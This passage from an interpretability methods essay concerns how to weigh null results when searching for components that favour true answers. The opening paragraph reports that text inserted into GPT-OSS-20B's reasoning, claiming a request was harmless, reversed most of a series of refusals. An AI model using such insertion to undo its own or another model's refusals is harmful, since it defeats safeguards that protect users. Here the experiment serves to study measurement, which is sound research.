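*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a null result that failed in this way. Text suggesting that a request was harmless, inserted at the start of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, reversed none of seven refusals. The upper bound on the reversal rate was therefore 43% by the shortcut and 35% by the exact formula. In a later series, the strongest version of the text reversed six of ten refusals, and five of ten when the test was repeated. The original bound applied only to the intervention as first designed.

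### Measuring the chance of detection

A positive control shows whether a method can detect anything. Du and colleagues' refusal comparison did this for directions. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, built a more complete control for a different question, whether models can report that someone has altered their activations. Eight open models answered yes or no after real and sham alterations, and overall their answers distinguished the two at about chance level (AUROC 0.5007). The pipeline could detect accurate reports, because a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to report such changes got all 100 real and all 100 sham cases right, on alterations absent from its training. Probes on the two models tested most thoroughly detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so those models contained information they failed to report.

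Ferrara's equivalence test puts the effect within 0.15 percentage points of chance, but this precision needs some caution. It comes from the two thoroughly tested models, while most of the others received only two questions from each benchmark. One of the two, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial. Constant answers can't distinguish real alterations from sham ones, and their lack of variation narrows the pooled interval without adding much evidence. The model's confidence in its answers did separate the two kinds of alteration, with an AUROC of 0.647. Counting changed answers could miss a truth selector in the same way.

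The control has to work at the same layer and position as the test. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of one moral direction lay within the space spanned by others. At the token just before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's answer, known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. A low score for any other direction at that token would not show that it lay outside the space, because the known moral directions also scored below that threshold. Activations at that token varied along only about 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 40 over the text of the request.

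A search for truth selectors has a natural positive control in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, in which Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four instruct models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. These neurons help produce the words "true" and "false", so they are not truth selectors in the sense used here. But a search that fails to find them on the same verdicts is unlikely to find a subtler part that chooses between two names.

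Finding a control that is easy to detect is little evidence that the search would find a weaker mechanism. To measure the search's power, a researcher can plant selectors of known strength. One way is to pick a few attention heads in the base model at random and train only those heads on matched pairs until the truth margin on unseen topics has risen by 0.2. The researcher repeats this with different heads and strengths, and trains further copies on pairs with scrambled labels. A colleague who doesn't know which copies are which then runs the full search on all of them. The power is the share of planted selectors found at each strength, and the false-positive rate is the share of scrambled copies in which the search reports a selector.

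Estimating the search's power precisely takes many copies of the model with planted selectors. If the search finds 16 of 20, its estimated power is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. If the false-positive rate is 5% and the odds that the model has a selector were even before the search, a negative result could then leave a probability between 6% and 32% that it has one.

The planted parts should also vary in form. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted 24 artificial units at a time in GPT-2 and three larger models, with several kinds of pathway to the output, including a distributed one and a silent one. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) warns that its planted experiment assumes that only a few interactions matter and that the method's list of candidates includes them. Natural mechanisms may violate both assumptions.

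Planted changes can also be unrealistically easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models trained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking, with the models they started from. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of unrelated web texts and translated it into words. A language-model agent that saw these results identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with them. The traces remained readable even when the narrowly trained models were compared with the base model, so that the difference also included all of chat training. Ordinary chat training alone left little or no such trace.

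A search could therefore score misleadingly well on a selector planted by training on truth pairs alone. Mixing in unrelated text reduces this problem. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts the agents failed. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, even the smaller addition also weakened the false facts that the training was meant to instil, so anyone who plants a selector this way has to measure its strength again after mixing. The most realistic way to plant one would be to add the truth pairs to a complete post-training run.

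### Mechanisms spread over many parts or protected by backups

Eftekharizadeh lists several ways a test can miss an influence, including when the influence acts through components that weren't tested. The influence may also be spread across too many components to measure. Suppose post-training raised the truth margin by 0.8 through 400 heads that each add 0.002. With a standard error of 0.05, no single head's effect would be detectable, and removing the ten highest-scoring heads would lower the margin by only 0.02.

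Changing larger and larger groups of heads would reveal this. The researcher ranks the heads on one set of questions, then restores the top 1, 10, 100 and 400 to their base-model weights and measures the margin on another set. Restoring base weights does less damage than removing 400 heads, which would harm the model whatever those heads did. Restoring random groups of the same sizes shows how much the margin falls just from mixing two models. If the margin falls in proportion to the number of top-ranked heads restored, the gain is real but not localised.

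Removing even a compact mechanism can have little visible effect if other components take over its function. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer and found that a later layer appeared to take over its function. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar but imperfect compensation for individual attention heads.

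The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads normally copy the name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed these heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit margin for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would predict. Since removing the three main heads lowered the margin by only 0.28, an equivalence test with a bound of 0.5 could have led researchers to conclude that those heads were unimportant.

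Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and after removing the main heads, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. The method is less proven elsewhere, since its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with a separate measure of compensation across 12 cases from four kinds of mechanism.

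Ahmad and colleagues argue that some apparent backups are counterweights, which oppose the main part while it is present and stop when its signal is gone. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both reduced opposition and added support in GPT-2 XL. After ten retrieval heads were removed, the rest of the network recovered 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that suppressed the answer less than usual, and 0.51 came from other components that supported it more.

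In either case, removing the candidate while holding later components at their original outputs shows what the candidate contributed before the network compensated. Removing it together with its suspected backups tests how much the model depends on the whole group. Groups of highly correlated neurons and any duplicate components added by post-training need the same joint test.

The method of removal can mislead too. Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting a neuron to zero doesn't necessarily remove its signal. If its activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, the neutral value is 3, and the signals are +1 and −1. Setting the neuron to zero changes both signals to −3, which triples the false statement's signal and both reverses and triples the true statement's. Setting the neuron to 3 removes the signal in both cases.

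### Mechanisms that the measurement overlooks

A linear probe misses truth if the model encodes it in a nonlinear combination of features. Suppose two features can each be +1 or −1, and a statement is true when they have the same sign. True statements have the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear probe can separate them fully, although the product of the two features separates them perfectly. A small nonlinear probe could detect this, but it could also learn to judge the statements itself, so it needs to be tested on unseen topics and compared with a probe trained on scrambled labels. Patching the whole activation between matched runs doesn't depend on how the model encodes truth. If patching moves the margin and a linear edit doesn't, the linear search has missed something.

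A search can also look in the wrong place. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, an intervention that removed harmful content affected refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had almost no effect at layer 16, probably because the response was already determined by then. A study of layer 16 alone would have produced a negative result. Patching whole layers at each key position in the prompt shows where the relevant information is, and the search can then narrow to heads, neurons and directions. A sweep over 32 layers and five positions involves 160 tests, of which about eight will reach the 5% level by chance, so the chosen location needs to be confirmed on new questions. Probes also need some questions that the model answers wrongly, so that they learn to detect the truth rather than the model's answer.

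A sparse autoencoder or crosscoder may lack a feature for the mechanism, in which case searching its features more thoroughly won't help. A researcher can test for this by copying only the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out, from one matched run into the other. If copying the whole activation moves the margin by 0.5 and copying the error alone moves it by 0.3, most of the effect may lie outside the dictionary. A null result for the dictionary's features would then be weak evidence that the model lacks the mechanism.

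The hardest selector to detect is one that acts only during long reasoning, for example by making the model abandon a tempting answer after checking it. Measuring the margin straight after the question would miss it. A researcher can give the base and post-trained models the same partial reasoning and measure the margin at several points in it, but once the text states an answer, both models may just copy it. A more direct test is to intervene while the model reasons, let it finish, and score the final answer.

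Ruling out a small effect requires large samples, because each attempt yields only a right or wrong answer. When accuracy is near 50%, a study needs about 1,700 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of ruling out a change of 5 percentage points. The study should also include a control intervention that disrupts the reasoning equally, because shorter or garbled reasoning would lower accuracy whether or not a mechanism for choosing true answers was involved.

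### From one failed search to a general claim

Negative results can support conclusions of very different strengths. The conclusion in each row of the table requires the evidence listed in that row and in every row above it.

| Conclusion | Further evidence required |
|---|---|
| This method found nothing in this model. | The search ran as planned, and no candidate did better than its control. |
| This model has no selector of the kind this method can find, above a stated strength. | Positive controls worked at the same layers and positions, the search recovered most planted selectors of that strength, and the best candidates passed equivalence tests. |
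| Post-training added no localised selector to this model. | Joint removal, whole-activation patching, tests of reconstruction error and interventions during reasoning found none. Any part that favours true answers has the same effect in the base model, within the bound. |
| Post-training of this kind rarely adds one. | The result held for several base models, sizes and repeated training runs, with a prevalence bound that allows for missed detections. |
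| Post-training installs no such part. | The result held across independent recipes, including long reinforcement learning on reasoning, with enough models to make the bound low. |

A null is most informative about a model whose choices between matched answers did improve, because something must then explain the improvement.

The last conclusion requires many independent models. Bringing the upper bound down to 5% takes 59 if detection is perfect and 74 if the search has 80% power. There may not be that many independent post-training recipes with public weights. Even then, the evidence would show only that selectors are rare, and a single well-confirmed example would refute the general claim.

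These tests cannot rule out a truth selector that is too diffuse for any of them to detect. However small an effect the researcher excludes for each component, enough smaller effects could add up to a real preference for true answers, and more data will not remove that possibility. But the claim under test was that post-training installs an identifiable part, in which a small set of components carries most of the effect. A preference spread over thousands of components would not meet that condition. It would still be worth knowing about, and the regression on truth margins can test for it without locating anything inside the network.

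The objection still has some force because whether a set is small depends on the units. A mechanism that looks spread out across heads could be a single direction that many heads write to, or it could be compact under a description nobody has tried. A negative conclusion should therefore include its units and bound, for example that no group of up to ten heads or 100 neurons accounts for more than 0.2 of the truth margin.
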